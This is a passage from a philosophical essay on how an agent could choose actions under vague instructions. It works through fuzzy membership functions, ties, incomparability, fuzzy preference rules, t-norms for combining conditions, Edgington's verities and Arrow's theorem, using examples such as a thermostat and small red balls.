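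| Shape | Example | Actions with the highest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-topped | "Warm", with degree 1 from 21°C to 25°C | A whole range |
| Peaked | "Close to 23°C", with degree 1 only at 23°C | One |
| Unbounded, never reaching 1 | "Much greater than 1", with degree 1 − 1/*n* | None |

A room at 22.9°C seems wholly warm, because nobody would hesitate to call it warm. Giving "warm" a peak at 23°C would get rid of the ties, but it would also imply that this room is not wholly warm. A function with that peak might describe how comfortable people find a room, or how typical an example of a warm room it is, rather than the degree to which the room is warm.

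A more transparent repair keeps the flat top and adds a tie-breaker. The agent could choose 21°C because it is the cheapest of the warm settings, or 23°C because the room would still be warm if the thermostat were wrong by two degrees in either direction. If the speaker usually keeps the room at 22°C, that is a good reason to choose it. Each tie-breaker is a sensible guess about what else the speaker wants, but none follows from "make the room warm".

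Picking a warm setting at random would also follow the instruction. In practice, though, something usually breaks the tie. For example, if a program tests the settings from lowest to highest and keeps the first one with the highest degree, it will always choose 21°C, even if its programmer never thought about ties.

### Acceptable functions with different peaks

If a word has many acceptable membership functions, as Smith's fuzzy plurivaluationism allows, different functions may give the highest degree to different actions. The acceptable functions for "small" in the playroom all ranked the balls in the same order, but those for "comfortable" might not agree on a ranking of temperatures. Suppose one acceptable function peaks at 21°C and another at 23°C, and both fall by 0.2 for every degree Celsius away from the peak.

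| Setting | Function with peak at 21°C | Function with peak at 23°C | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 21°C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 22°C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 23°C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 24°C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both functions rank 21°C above 20°C and 23°C above 24°C. They rank the settings from 21°C to 23°C differently, and if both functions are acceptable, no further fact about "comfortable" determines which ranking is correct.

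Taking the average doesn't settle the choice either, because the average is 0.8 at every setting from 21°C to 23°C. The setting with the highest average also depends on how we label the scale. If we square the degrees first, the average is 0.68 at 21°C and 23°C but 0.64 at 22°C, so the agent should choose one of the ends. If we take square roots, it should choose the middle. Neither relabelling changes how either function ranks the settings. The agent could break the tie by giving one function more weight, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

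A cautious agent could choose the setting whose lower degree is highest, 22°C. This choice stays the same if we relabel both functions' degrees in the same way, but it moves to about 21.7°C if we square only the first function's degrees. The agent therefore needs a common scale, on which 0.8 from one function means the same as 0.8 from the other. The agent also needs a reason to be cautious, since a speaker who asked for a comfortable room may not mind a setting that is perfect on one acceptable understanding of the word and mediocre on another.

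The agent could also keep only the comparisons on which the functions agree. It would then rank 21°C above 20°C but leave 21°C and 23°C unranked. *Rational choice based on vague preferences* (1994) similarly finds that preferences whose degrees need not be completely ordered arise naturally when we combine several exact rankings into one.

### Actions that cannot be ranked

Weatherson (2005), in *True, Truer, Truest*, accepts that some statements are truer than others but denies that all statements can be ranked from false to true. On his view, two statements can fail to be equally true even though neither is truer than the other.

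Suppose that "the crimson ball is small" is borderline and that all statements lie on a single line. Then either the statement is at least as true as its negation, or the negation is at least as true as the statement. Weatherson holds that "A and B" is as true as it can be without being truer than A or truer than B. In the first case, then, "the ball is small and it isn't" must be exactly as true as "the ball isn't small". But a contradiction is wholly false, so "the ball isn't small" is wholly false too, which makes the ball clearly small and not borderline. By the same reasoning, the ball is clearly not small in the second case. Weatherson concludes that the assumption that all statements lie on a single line is the least plausible of the assumptions.

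A fuzzy logician would keep the linear ordering of degrees and give up the assumption that every contradiction is wholly false. If the crimson ball is small to degree 0.7, then "the ball is small and it isn't" has degree 0.3, under the rule that a conjunction takes the lower of its conjuncts' degrees. How convincing Weatherson's argument is depends largely on whether one can accept that result.

Weatherson also suggests a rough way to compare statements. Statement A is truer than statement B if every acceptable way of making the words precise that makes B true also makes A true, and some others make A true but not B. In the playroom, "small" could have a cut-off at 6, 7.5 or 9 centimetres. The standard for "red" could be lenient, so that all three balls pass, middling, so that only the rust and crimson balls pass, or strict, so that only the crimson ball passes. These give nine ways of making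 "small red ball" precise. The table shows the standards for "red" on which each ball counts as a small red ball at each cut-off. It also includes a fourth ball, rust-coloured and 8.5 centimetres across.

| Ball | Cut-off at 6 cm | Cut-off at 7.5 cm | Cut-off at 9 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson, 8 cm | None | None | Lenient, middling, strict |
| Orange-red, 4 cm | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |
| Rust, 7 cm | None | Lenient, middling | Lenient, middling |
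| Rust-coloured, 8.5 cm | None | None | Lenient, middling |

The crimson ball and the 7-centimetre rust ball are both better than the fourth ball, because each qualifies on every way of making the words precise on which the fourth does, and on others too. But none of the three original balls is better than another, because each qualifies on some way of making the words precise on which the other two fail.

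One might object that some comparisons between different words are obvious. Weatherson discusses an example from Elizabeth Harman in which George Washington is only just short of clearly honest, while France is only just a borderline case of "hexagonal". "George Washington is honest" then seems truer than "France is hexagonal". On Weatherson's theory, neither is truer, because how strict we are about honesty has nothing to do with how strict we are about hexagons. Weatherson answers that the objection is persuasive only if we already assume that all statements can be ranked in a single order of truth. This may be a fair reply about truth, but it leaves an agent without a ranking when they must choose between the crimson ball, which is a better case of "red", and the orange-red ball, which is a better case of "small".

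The economist Amartya Sen has argued that reasonable choice doesn't require a complete ranking. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. The 41 warm thermostat settings are all optimal, since each is as good as any other. The three balls are maximal but not optimal.

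In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the historic city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Even after reasoning as carefully as anyone could, he may find that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. Sen thinks that Ashraf can reasonably choose either option, so long as he doesn't choose something worse than one of them.

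Sen distinguishes this from cases in which the ranking is only temporarily incomplete. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, although one of them probably was. An agent in a dim room may be in the same position and should perhaps switch on a lamp. If the agent can already see and measure the balls, it has nothing left to find out. It has to act in either case. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that an agent may have to choose whether or not it has finished judging. Bringing any of the three balls is better than coming back with nothing, just as eating either haystack was better than starving.

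So the agent could follow a weaker rule and choose any action that no available action improves on. When there are finitely many actions, at least one always qualifies. However, unranked actions are not tied. If two actions are tied, a slight improvement to one makes it the better one. Making the crimson ball a millimetre smaller would be a slight improvement, but the ball would still be unranked against the orange-red one.

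This can leave the agent worse off if it makes several choices in a row. Suppose it is carrying the crimson ball and comes across the orange-red one. Neither is better, so it might swap them. Then it finds the 8.5-centimetre ball, which is neither better nor worse than the orange-red one, so it might swap again. It would now be carrying a ball that is definitely worse than the one it started with. To avoid this, the agent needs to remember what it has given up or refuse to swap without a positive reason, and neither policy is part of the instruction "Bring me a small red ball".

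Another repair is to complete the ranking by counting. The rust ball qualifies on four of the nine ways of making the words precise, and the crimson and orange-red balls on three each, so the agent should bring the rust ball. But this gives all nine equal weight. If the 9-centimetre cut-off had 60 per cent of the weight and the other two cut-offs 20 per cent each, with the three standards for "red" still equal, the crimson ball would come first with 0.6, ahead of the rust ball with 0.53 and the orange-red ball with 0.33. The agent could use weights of the kind that Iacona and Iaquinto propose, but they would need to be fairly exact to decide between the crimson and rust balls.

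### When "fits better" is itself a matter of degree

"Fits the instruction better" may be vague too, although it has been treated as precise so far. People might hesitate over whether a dull ball of exactly the right hue fits "red" better than a bright one that is slightly too orange. "The dull ball fits better" would then be a borderline statement.

Researchers on fuzzy preference represent this by giving each comparison a degree. Let R(*x*, *y*) be the degree to which *x* fits at least as well as *y*. Orlovski (1983), in *Problems of Decision-Making with Fuzzy Information*, describes a way to choose using these degrees. If R(*x*, *y*) is greater than R(*y*, *x*), *x* leads *y* by the difference. For each option, the agent finds the largest lead that any other option has over it and subtracts this from 1. The result is the option's degree of non-dominance, and the agent chooses the option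 with the highest degree.

Suppose the agent is comparing three reddish balls, A, B and C.

| Comparison | Degree to which the first fits at least as well | Degree to which the second fits at least as well | Lead | Lead after squaring both degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B with C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| C with A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Ball A leads B, B leads C, and C leads A. Such a circle can arise when A has a better hue than B, B is brighter than C, and C is more saturated than A. B leads C by only 0.1, so C has the highest degree of non-dominance, 0.9, compared with 0.88 for A and 0.8 for B. If we only relabel the scale for a single condition, by squaring its degrees, B's lead over C becomes 0.15 while C's lead over A stays at 0.12, so the agent should now choose A instead of C.

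This can't happen if there are no circles. Montero De Juan and Tejada Cazorla (1988), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of Orlovsky's choice set*, report that, with finitely many options, a condition ruling out circles is necessary and sufficient for some option to have no rival ahead of it. Bouyssou, in *Acyclic fuzzy preferences and the Orlovsky choice function*, points out that without circles, Orlovski's rule depends only on which of R(*x*, *y*) and R(*y*, *x*) is larger, not on how much larger it is. The rule therefore makes little use of the fuzziness it was designed for. When there are circles, the size of the difference does matter, and the agent again needs exact numbers.

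We could try to rule out circles by requiring the degrees to be transitive. In one common version, if *x* fits at least as well as *y* to one degree, and *y* fits at least as well as *z* to another, then *x* fits at least as well as *z* to at least the lower of the two degrees. Bouyssou notes that this is enough to rule out circles.

However, the requirement is probably too strong. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson, 2021) allows statements such as "this is at least as bad as that" to be true to a degree. For two very different kinds of bad thing, it might be true to degree 0.25 that 100 units of the first are at least as bad as 100 of the second, and also true to degree 0.25 that 100 of the second are at least as bad as 101 of the first. The requirement then implies, to degree 0.25 or more, that 100 units of the first bad thing are at least as bad as 101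 units of it, which should be plainly false. Requiring only that the degree be at least the product of the two lowers the minimum to 0.0625, which is still too high.

The same thing can happen with balls. It might be true to degree 0.25 that an 8.1-centimetre crimson ball fits "small red ball" at least as well as some orange-red ball, and true to the same degree that the orange-red ball fits at least as well as an 8-centimetre crimson one. If the two crimson balls are exactly the same colour and both are borderline cases of "small", it shouldn't follow that the larger one fits at least as well as the smaller one to any degree above 0.

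One of the versions Knutsson finds more acceptable adds the two degrees and subtracts 1. In the example this gives a negative number, so nothing follows about the two crimson balls. But this version allows circles, and the degrees in the table above satisfy it.

It also weakens long chains of comparisons. Knutsson is mainly interested in arguments that move in small steps from torture to mild headaches, which are meant to cast doubt on the view that enough torture is worse than any number of headaches. Such arguments are valid with the stronger kinds of transitivity but generally not with this one. An agent that searches a row of balls by comparing each new ball with its current choice has a similar problem, because tiny losses add up over hundreds of swaps, as in the sorites paradox.

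Under Orlovski's rule, the agent also maximizes a degree, the degree to which no other action fits better. Actions can tie on this degree too, and people could disagree about the numbers behind it just as they disagree about the membership function for "comfortable". In one of Orlovski's examples, four options have degrees of non-dominance of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The third looks like the rational choice, but Orlovski warns that it would be misleading to offer the decision-maker only that option, because they may know something relevant that the calculation left out.

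## How can the degrees of several conditions be combined into one?

The rust ball in the playroom is red to degree 0.8 and small to degree 0.8. The degree to which it is both small and red depends on the combination rule. The minimum rule, which Bellman and Zadeh used, takes the lower of the two degrees and gives 0.8. The product rule multiplies them and gives 0.64. The Łukasiewicz rule, familiar from the sorites paradox, adds them and subtracts 1, which gives 0.6 (a negative result counts as 0). All three rules give the crimson ball 0.7 and the orange-red ball 0.6. An agent that uses the minimum rule will therefore bring the rust ball, while one that uses either of the other rules will bring the crimson ball.

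The three rules are all t-norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fuzzy logic, a t-norm has to meet four requirements. The order of the conditions doesn't affect the result, and neither does the way we group three or more of them. Raising the degree of one condition never lowers the result. And if one condition has degree 1, the result is the degree of the other. A t-norm therefore never gives more than the lower of two degrees, because raising the higher one to 1 would make the result equal to the lower one, and can't reduce the result. So no t-norm gives a higher result than the minimum. There are infinitely many other t-norms, but every continuous one consists of the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule, each covering its own stretches of the scale.

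The average of the two degrees is not a t-norm. A scarlet beach ball is red to degree 1 and small to degree 0, so its average is 0.5, even though it isn't a small red ball. The average is better understood as an overall score for a ball than as the degree of truth of "this ball is small and red". It is still worth comparing with the t-norms, because anyone who scores options on several criteria is likely to try it.

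### Four balls and four rules

Suppose the room now contains four different balls. Their degrees of "small" come from the same membership function as before, and their degrees of "red" are again stipulated.

| Ball | Diameter | Red | Small | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 8.5 cm | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
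| C | 8.6 cm | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| D | 10 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

B scores highest under the minimum, C under the product, and A under both the Łukasiewicz rule and the average. The last two give the same result because they both depend on the sum of the degrees.

If the agent swaps A for C, redness falls by 0.2 and smallness rises by 0.14, so the average falls. The product rises slightly, because redness falls by 20 per cent while smallness rises by 28 per cent, and 0.8 × 1.28 is 1.024. The minimum depends only on each ball's lower degree, which is 0.5 for A and 0.64 for C, so C scores much higher on it.

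It then favours B over C because B is a millimetre narrower, even though C is much redder. The minimum also ties A with D, although A is redder and equally small. A speaker who was given D when A was available would have good reason to complain. The Łukasiewicz rule errs in the other direction by giving D, which is half red and half small, degree 0, the same as a blue beach ball.

The rules' results differ more as conditions are added. If a speaker lists ten conditions and an action satisfies each to degree 0.9, the minimum and the average are still 0.9, but the product is about 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.

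Repeating a condition can also change which object is chosen. If the speaker asks for a "small, little red ball", the minimum is the same as before, but the average now counts smallness twice. A scores 0.67 and C scores 0.69, so the choice changes from A to C under the average, and it does under the Łukasiewicz rule too. People rarely say "small, little", but they do ask for things that meet overlapping conditions, such as small and light, or clean and tidy.

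### What happens when we relabel the degrees

Relabelling the scale can change which action has the highest degree when there are two conditions, although it never did with one. For example, one relabelling replaces every degree *x* with *x*/(2 − *x*), which turns 0.5 into 0.33, and another replaces it with 2*x*/(1 + *x*), which turns 0.5 into 0.67. The table shows the winning ball and the runner-up under each rule.

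| Rule | Original degrees | With *x*/(2 − *x*) | With 2*x*/(1 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | B 0.65, C 0.64 | B 0.481, C 0.471 | B 0.788, C 0.780 |
| Product | C 0.512, A 0.5 | A 0.333, C 0.314 | C 0.694, A 0.667 |
| Łukasiewicz | A 0.5, C 0.44 | A 0.333, C 0.137 | C 0.669, A 0.667 |
| Average | A 0.75, C 0.72 | A 0.667, C 0.569 | C 0.835, A 0.833 |

The first relabelling changes the product rule's choice from C to A, and the second changes the choice of the average and the Łukasiewicz rule from A to C. Insisting that the original degrees are the true ones would not help, because the two formulas undo each other. If the agent had started with the figures from the first relabelling, the second formula would have turned them into our "original" degrees.

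Averaging the degrees makes equal differences count equally, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much as going from 0.9 to 1. Multiplying them makes equal ratios count equally. Both methods therefore assume that the exact sizes of the degrees are meaningful, which the objection from artificial precision calls into question.

Taking the minimum requires only the order of the degrees, because the lower of two degrees is still the lower one after any relabelling that preserves order. B therefore ranks first under any such relabelling, as long as it is the same for every condition. Similarly, the encyclopedia's entry describes Gödel–Dummett logic, which uses the minimum, as the only t-norm logic in which the order of the degrees alone determines whether a formula holds. The entry suggests that we can see it as a logic of comparative truth.

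But the minimum compares a degree of "red" with a degree of "small", so the two conditions have to share one scale, as the two functions for "comfortable" did. If we square only the degrees of "red", B's redness falls to 0.42 and C's to 0.64, and C now has the higher minimum. The rule therefore assumes that 0.65 for "red" means the same as 0.65 for "small", which is a strong assumption because the two numbers come from separate membership functions. Critics questioned this assumption when they asked whether "Peter is nice" could be truer than "Peter is small".

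### Tie-breakers, weights and partial compensation

If two balls have the same worst degree, the agent can break the tie by comparing their next-worst degrees. A and D both have 0.5 as their worst degree, but A's other degree is 1 and D's is 0.5, so A wins. The ranking this rule gives also stays the same under any common relabelling. However, the rule doesn't change how B and C are ranked, because their worst degrees differ by 0.01 and so aren't tied.

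The repair has a less obvious drawback if the degrees can take any value between 0 and 1, because the agent then can't represent the ranking by giving each ball a single number. The balls that share a given worst degree would need their own interval of numbers, and these intervals couldn't overlap. There are too many possible worst degrees for all the intervals to fit on the number line. So the agent gets a ranking of balls but no combined degree to maximize. This isn't a problem in a room with four balls, because the agent can number them from first to last.

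Weights let one condition count for more than another. Suppose the agent takes a weighted average, with weight *w* on redness and 1 − *w* on smallness.

| Weight on redness | Best ball |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | B |
| From 0.06 to 0.41 | C |
| Above 0.41 | A |

With equal weights, A wins narrowly. A speaker who cares 1.5 times as much about size as about colour should get C. She might well say that size matters more to her, but she is much less likely to say that it matters 1.4 or 1.5 times as much. The product can also be weighted, using exponents, and its choice changes from C to A once redness has about 53 per cent of the total weight.

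An average lets a high degree on one condition make up for a low degree on the other, however low, while the minimum allows no such compensation. The agent could mix the two, for example with a score that is 30 per cent minimum and 70 per cent average. A then scores 0.675, B scores 0.65 and C scores 0.696, so C wins. C wins with any mixture that is between 18 and 87 per cent minimum, so someone who wants some compensation but not too much has a fairly clear reason to prefer C on these figures. Like the average, the mixture is sensitive to labels, and somebody still has to decide how much compensation is right.

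### Giles's betting game

The choice between these rules need not be a matter of taste, because in 1974 Robin Giles gave the degrees a meaning from which a rule follows. He described a game in which two players make claims. Each simple statement has an experiment attached to it, which may succeed on one occasion and fail on another. A player who asserts the statement pays the other a dollar if the experiment fails. The statement's risk is the chance that its experiment fails, and its degree of truth is 1 minus that risk.

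Further rules break complex claims down into simple ones. If I claim "if P, then Q", you may assert P, and I then have to assert Q. I pay if Q fails, and you pay if P fails. If that looks like a bad bet, you can leave my claim alone. My expected loss is therefore the risk of Q minus the risk of P, or zero if P is riskier. Subtracting this loss from 1 gives the degree of truth of "if P, then Q" in Łukasiewicz's logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports that if both players play well, my expected loss on any claim is 1 minus its degree of truth in that logic.

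The game has two versions of "and". In the version the entry lists, I claim "P and Q", you choose P or Q, and I have to assert the one you chose. You will choose the riskier statement, so the degree of "P and Q" is the minimum of the two degrees.

To get the Łukasiewicz rule, we can read "P and Q" as "it is not the case that if P, then not Q", and "not P" as "if P, then F", where F is a statement that always fails. In the game, I can then either pay a dollar or assert both P and Q and pay a dollar for each one that fails. My expected loss is the sum of the two risks, up to a maximum of one dollar. For ball C, the risks are 0.2 for "red" and 0.36 for "small", which add up to 0.56, so the degree is 0.44, as in the table.

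Suppose instead that I pay a single dollar if at least one of the two experiments fails, and that the experiments are independent. The combined degree is then the product of the two degrees. For C, the chance that both experiments succeed is 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.512.

The game therefore supports the Łukasiewicz rule if faults add up. They do for a speaker who marks a ball down once for being a bit too orange and again for being a bit too big. If she only notices the worst fault, the minimum fits her judgments better. We can't tell from the game which kind of speaker she is.

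It is also unclear what the experiment would be. Showing the ball to a randomly chosen passer-by and asking whether it is red would equate the degree of truth with the share of people who say yes, but the two can differ.

### A ball that is red or orange

The minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule are all truth-functional, meaning that the degree of the whole depends only on the degrees of the parts, not on what the parts are about. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Suppose a ball midway between red and orange is red to degree 0.5 and orange to degree 0.5. The rule for "or" usually paired with the minimum takes the higher of the two degrees, so "the ball is red or orange" has degree 0.5, which seems far too low. MacFarlane's *Philosophical Logic* presents Kit Fine's version of the case, a blob on the border between red and pink. Fine argued that the blob definitely has one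 of the two colours, although it may be unsettled which.

The low degree could lead an agent to choose the wrong ball. Suppose the speaker asks for a ball that is red or orange, and the only alternative to the midway ball is a pinkish one, red to degree 0.6 and not orange at all. The pinkish ball scores higher, even though the midway ball looks like just what she asked for.

"And" causes a similar problem, because the minimum allows contradictions to be partly true. For example, "the midway ball is red and not red" has degree 0.5. Iacona and Iaquinto repeat the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of somebody drifting off to sleep. At some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true, so the minimum makes "he is awake and he is asleep" just as true as either of them, even though being awake excludes being asleep.

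No truth-functional rule can avoid this kind of problem. The midway ball satisfies "red" and "not red" to the same degree, 0.5, so any such rule must give "red and red" the same degree as "red and not red". The Łukasiewicz rule gives both degree 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 is 0. The matching rule for "or" gives "red or orange" degree 1, but it also gives "red or red" degree 1.

Another option is to change the rule for "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, in the logics of the minimum and the product, the negation defined using "if" gives "not red" degree 0 unless the ball is red to degree exactly 0. "Red and not red" is then always wholly false, but a request for a ball that isn't red would rule out any ball that is even slightly red.

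Williamson also has a case with two objects, in which Pollux is a millimetre taller than Castor and both are borderline tall. "Castor is tall and Pollux isn't" should be wholly false, but its degree under the minimum is about 0.5. The same problem could arise in the playroom if a speaker asked for a bag that contains one small ball and one that isn't small. One bag holds balls of 5 and 9 centimetres. The 5-centimetre ball is small to degree 1 and the 9-centimetre ball is not small to degree 0.4, so the bag gets 0.4. The other bag holds balls of 10 and 10.1 centimetres. The first is small to degree 0.5 and the second is not small to degree 0.51, so the bag gets 0.5. The agent would therefore bring the second bag, even though its two balls are almost the same size.

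### Edgington's rule

Edgington's verities handle these cases because they obey the laws of probability. According to Keefe, Edgington calculates the verity of "A and B" by multiplying the verity of A by the *conditional* verity of B given A, which is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. In Keefe's example, Tim and Tek are both borderline tall and Tim is slightly taller. If we decided to count Tek as tall, we would have to count Tim as tall too, so the conditional verity of "Tim is not tall" given "Tek is tall" is 0. "Tek is tall and Tim is not" therefore has verity 0, whatever the separate verities of its two parts are.

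For "red or orange", we add the verities of the parts and subtract the verity of their conjunction. The ball midway between red and orange can't be both, so "red or orange" gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0, which is 1. "Red and not red" gets 0. The bags also get the right scores. Of the thousand equally weighted cut-offs for "small", which run from 5 to 14.99 centimetres, 400 separate the 5-centimetre ball from the 9-centimetre one, so that bag scores 0.4. Only 10 separate the 10-centimetre ball from the 10.1-centimetre one, so that bag scores 0.01.

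Verities also show when each truth-functional rule gives the right answer. Ball B, for example, is red on 65 per cent of the weighted ways of making "red" precise, and small on 65 per cent of the weighted ways of making "small" precise. How often it is both depends on how the standards for the two words vary together.

| How the standards for "red" and "small" are related | Verity of "B is red and small" | Rule that gives this result | Best of the four balls |
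|---|---|---|---|
| A strict standard for one goes with a strict standard for the other | 0.65 | Minimum | B |
| Neither has anything to do with the other | 0.42 | Product | C |
| A strict standard for one goes with a lenient standard for the other | 0.3 | Łukasiewicz | A |

The verity of a conjunction must lie between the Łukasiewicz result and the minimum. For ball A, both limits are 0.5. For the other balls, the agent also needs to know how the conditions are related. Colour and size seem unrelated, which favours the product and ball C. But a speaker who is strict about one may also be strict about the other, so that her standards rise and fall together, which favours B. The fixed levels of scepticism in the "voting semantics" also favour B.

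Keefe has raised worries about conditional verity in cases less straightforward than that of Tim and Tek, where one man's height settles what follows for the other. "Small given red" may be easy, because deciding to call a ball red gives us no reason to change our minds about its size. But if the speaker asks for a toy that is cheerful and childish, there may be no fact about how much more cheerful a toy becomes when we decide to count it as childish. Keefe also points out that our inclination to believe a statement is often a decent guide to the verity of simple statements but can be a bad guide for compound ones. So an agent couldn't rely on the speaker's sense of how true the whole description is.

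### What degree theorists can reply

Defenders of truth-functional rules can question the intuitions behind the objection, and MacFarlane sets out how they might do so. If "Pollux is tall" and "Pollux is not tall" are each no more true than false, it is unclear why "Pollux is tall and not tall" should be completely false. If someone asked whether Pollux is tall, we might well say "He is and he isn't." And once we allow a contradiction to be half true, it is less shocking that "Castor is tall and Pollux isn't" can be half true as well.

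The reply has some force for "he is and he isn't", which people do say. It seems weaker for the other examples. Nobody who sees two men whose heights differ by a millimetre says that one is tall and the other isn't. A degree theorist could add that "it's red or orange" is an odd description of the midway ball, and that its oddness shows the description isn't wholly true. That may be right about descriptions, but "bring me one that's red or orange" is a natural instruction, and it would be strange to scold an agent for bringing the midway ball.

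Another reply is that fuzzy logic can have more than one "and". The logics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes typically contain both the minimum and a stronger "and". The stronger one helps with the sorites paradox. MacFarlane cites Weatherson's observation that people find "it is not the case that this ball is small and the next one isn't" just as convincing as the version with "if". Under the minimum, the degree of this sentence falls to about 0.5 for balls in the middle of the range, which doesn't explain why people find it convincing. Under the stronger Łukasiewicz "and", its degree is 0.999 throughout the range.

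But someone then has to decide which "and" the speaker means. For the bags, the Łukasiewicz rule gives the right results, 0.4 and 0.01. If the speaker asks for a bag in which both balls are small, the minimum works better. For the balls of 10 and 10.1 centimetres it gives 0.49, whereas the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0, as if they were definitely not both small. The choice of "and" depends on how the conditions are related, which a truth-functional rule was supposed to let us ignore.

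For "small" and "red", the objection is less serious than it looks. The two conditions are at least roughly unrelated, so an agent that multiplies their degrees will usually be close to the verity. The agent should be more careful with instructions that contain "not", "or", or two words that depend on the same quantity.

### Arrow's theorem and adjectives with many dimensions

There may also be no satisfactory rule for combining conditions. Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem of this kind in 1951 about combining people's preferences into a single ranking for society. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) applies it to words such as "healthy". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on dimensions such as heart health, muscle strength and freedom from disease, just as whether one ball fits "small red ball" better than another depends on size and colour. Each dimension corresponds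 to a voter in Arrow's theorem. If there are finitely many dimensions and at least three objects to compare, no rule can satisfy all of the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means in the playroom |
|---|---|
| Order only | Relabelling the degrees of "red", "small" or both never changes the overall ranking, even if the two relabellings differ |
| A full ranking | Any two balls are comparable, and if X fits at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, then X fits at least as well as Z |
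| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of degrees |
| Weak Pareto | A ball that is both redder and smaller than another fits better |
| Independence | How two balls compare depends only on their own degrees |
| No dictator | There is no condition that settles every comparison in which the balls differ on it |

We can see why with balls A and C. Suppose A is redder and C is smaller, and they tie overall. A third ball that is slightly less red and slightly larger than C, but still smaller than A, loses to C on both conditions, so it must also lose to A, which is tied with C. If the third ball is instead slightly redder and slightly smaller than C, but still less red than A, it beats C on both conditions, so it must also beat A. In both cases the third ball is smaller and less red than A, so if only the order on each condition counted, A couldn't beat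 it in one case and lose to it in the other.

So A and C can't tie, and one condition has to take priority. Suppose it is redness. Similar reasoning shows that redness must then be a dictator, meaning that it takes priority in every conflict, however small the difference in colour and however large the difference in size. The agent would have to prefer a scarlet beach ball to a marble that was very slightly less red.

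People use words like "healthy" without difficulty, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one assumption must be given up, not that such words are incoherent. They regard weak Pareto as almost incontestable, the ban on dictators as reasonable, and independence as fairly plausible. The unrestricted domain is more open to doubt. Hardly anyone has brilliant verbal intelligence and terrible spatial reasoning, so "intelligent" might not need a rule for such people. But impossibility results still hold under several weaker versions of this assumption, and some conditions, such as those on a ball's colour and size, can be met to any degree in any combination.

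D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider two other assumptions better candidates for rejection. One is the demand for a full ranking, which must be both transitive and complete. Without transitivity, the agent could prefer whichever ball wins on more conditions, but with three or more conditions its preferences might form a cycle. Without completeness, the agent could count one ball as fitting at least as well as another only if it does at least as well on every condition. A, B and C would then all beat D but be unranked against one another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this rule leaves too many things unranked to fit ordinary words such as "healthier". Under it, Suzy couldn't be healthier than Bill if he did better than her in even one minor respect.

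We could instead drop "order only", as every rule in the four-ball table does. The minimum compares levels across conditions, which is why squaring only the degrees of "red" changed its choice. We can use weighted averages if distances on each scale are meaningful and comparable across scales, so that a gain of 0.14 in smallness can be less than a loss of 0.2 in redness. Weighted products need meaningful ratios, but no comparison of units between scales. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's example for products is "large", which may depend on length, mass and volume. Switching from centimetres to inches multiplies all the lengths by the same number, so the ranking by product stays the same. This argument supports multiplying underlying quantities, but it doesn't carry over directly to degrees of truth, which have no unit to switch.

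*Multidimensional welfare aggregation* reaches a similar conclusion about welfare, or how well off people are. It finds that whether an attractive procedure exists depends on how far we can measure welfare and compare it, both between people and between its dimensions.

A degree theorist has a natural reason to drop "order only", because degrees of truth are supposed to be degrees of the same thing, truth, whatever the statement is about. If that is right, 0.65 for "red" and 0.65 for "small" are comparable, and the theorem doesn't apply. This answer depends on the claim that all statements share one scale of truth. Weatherson rejects that claim, so he would have to give up the full ranking instead.

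Dropping "order only" also takes us from having no rule to having too many. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that even if we settle on weighted averages, there are infinitely many possible weights, and the word and context usually don't determine which to use. They take this as a reason to think comparisons such as "healthier than" are often vague. Suppose Bill has better muscles than Suzy, and imagine a series of possible Suzys, each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is clearly at least as healthy, but there is no obvious point at which this changes.

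The same holds for A and C. With a weighted average, C fits better if redness has a weight of 0.4, but A fits better if its weight is 0.42. If both weights are acceptable for "small red ball", then "C fits better than A" is a borderline statement, even if the agent knows every degree in the table exactly.

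## How should degrees of satisfaction count when the facts are uncertain too?

In the playroom, the agent could see and measure every ball. Now suppose the speaker asks for a red ball, and one of the balls is in a closed bag. The agent only glimpsed it going in, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is crimson, a 30 per cent chance that it is orange-red and a 20 per cent chance that it is blue. A coral ball, red to degree 0.7, is in plain view. Should the agent bring the ball in the bag or the coral one?

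An obvious method is to multiply each possible degree by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected degree.

| Ball in the bag | Probability | Degree of "red" | Probability × degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Orange-red | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.68 |

The coral ball wins narrowly, by 0.7 to 0.68.

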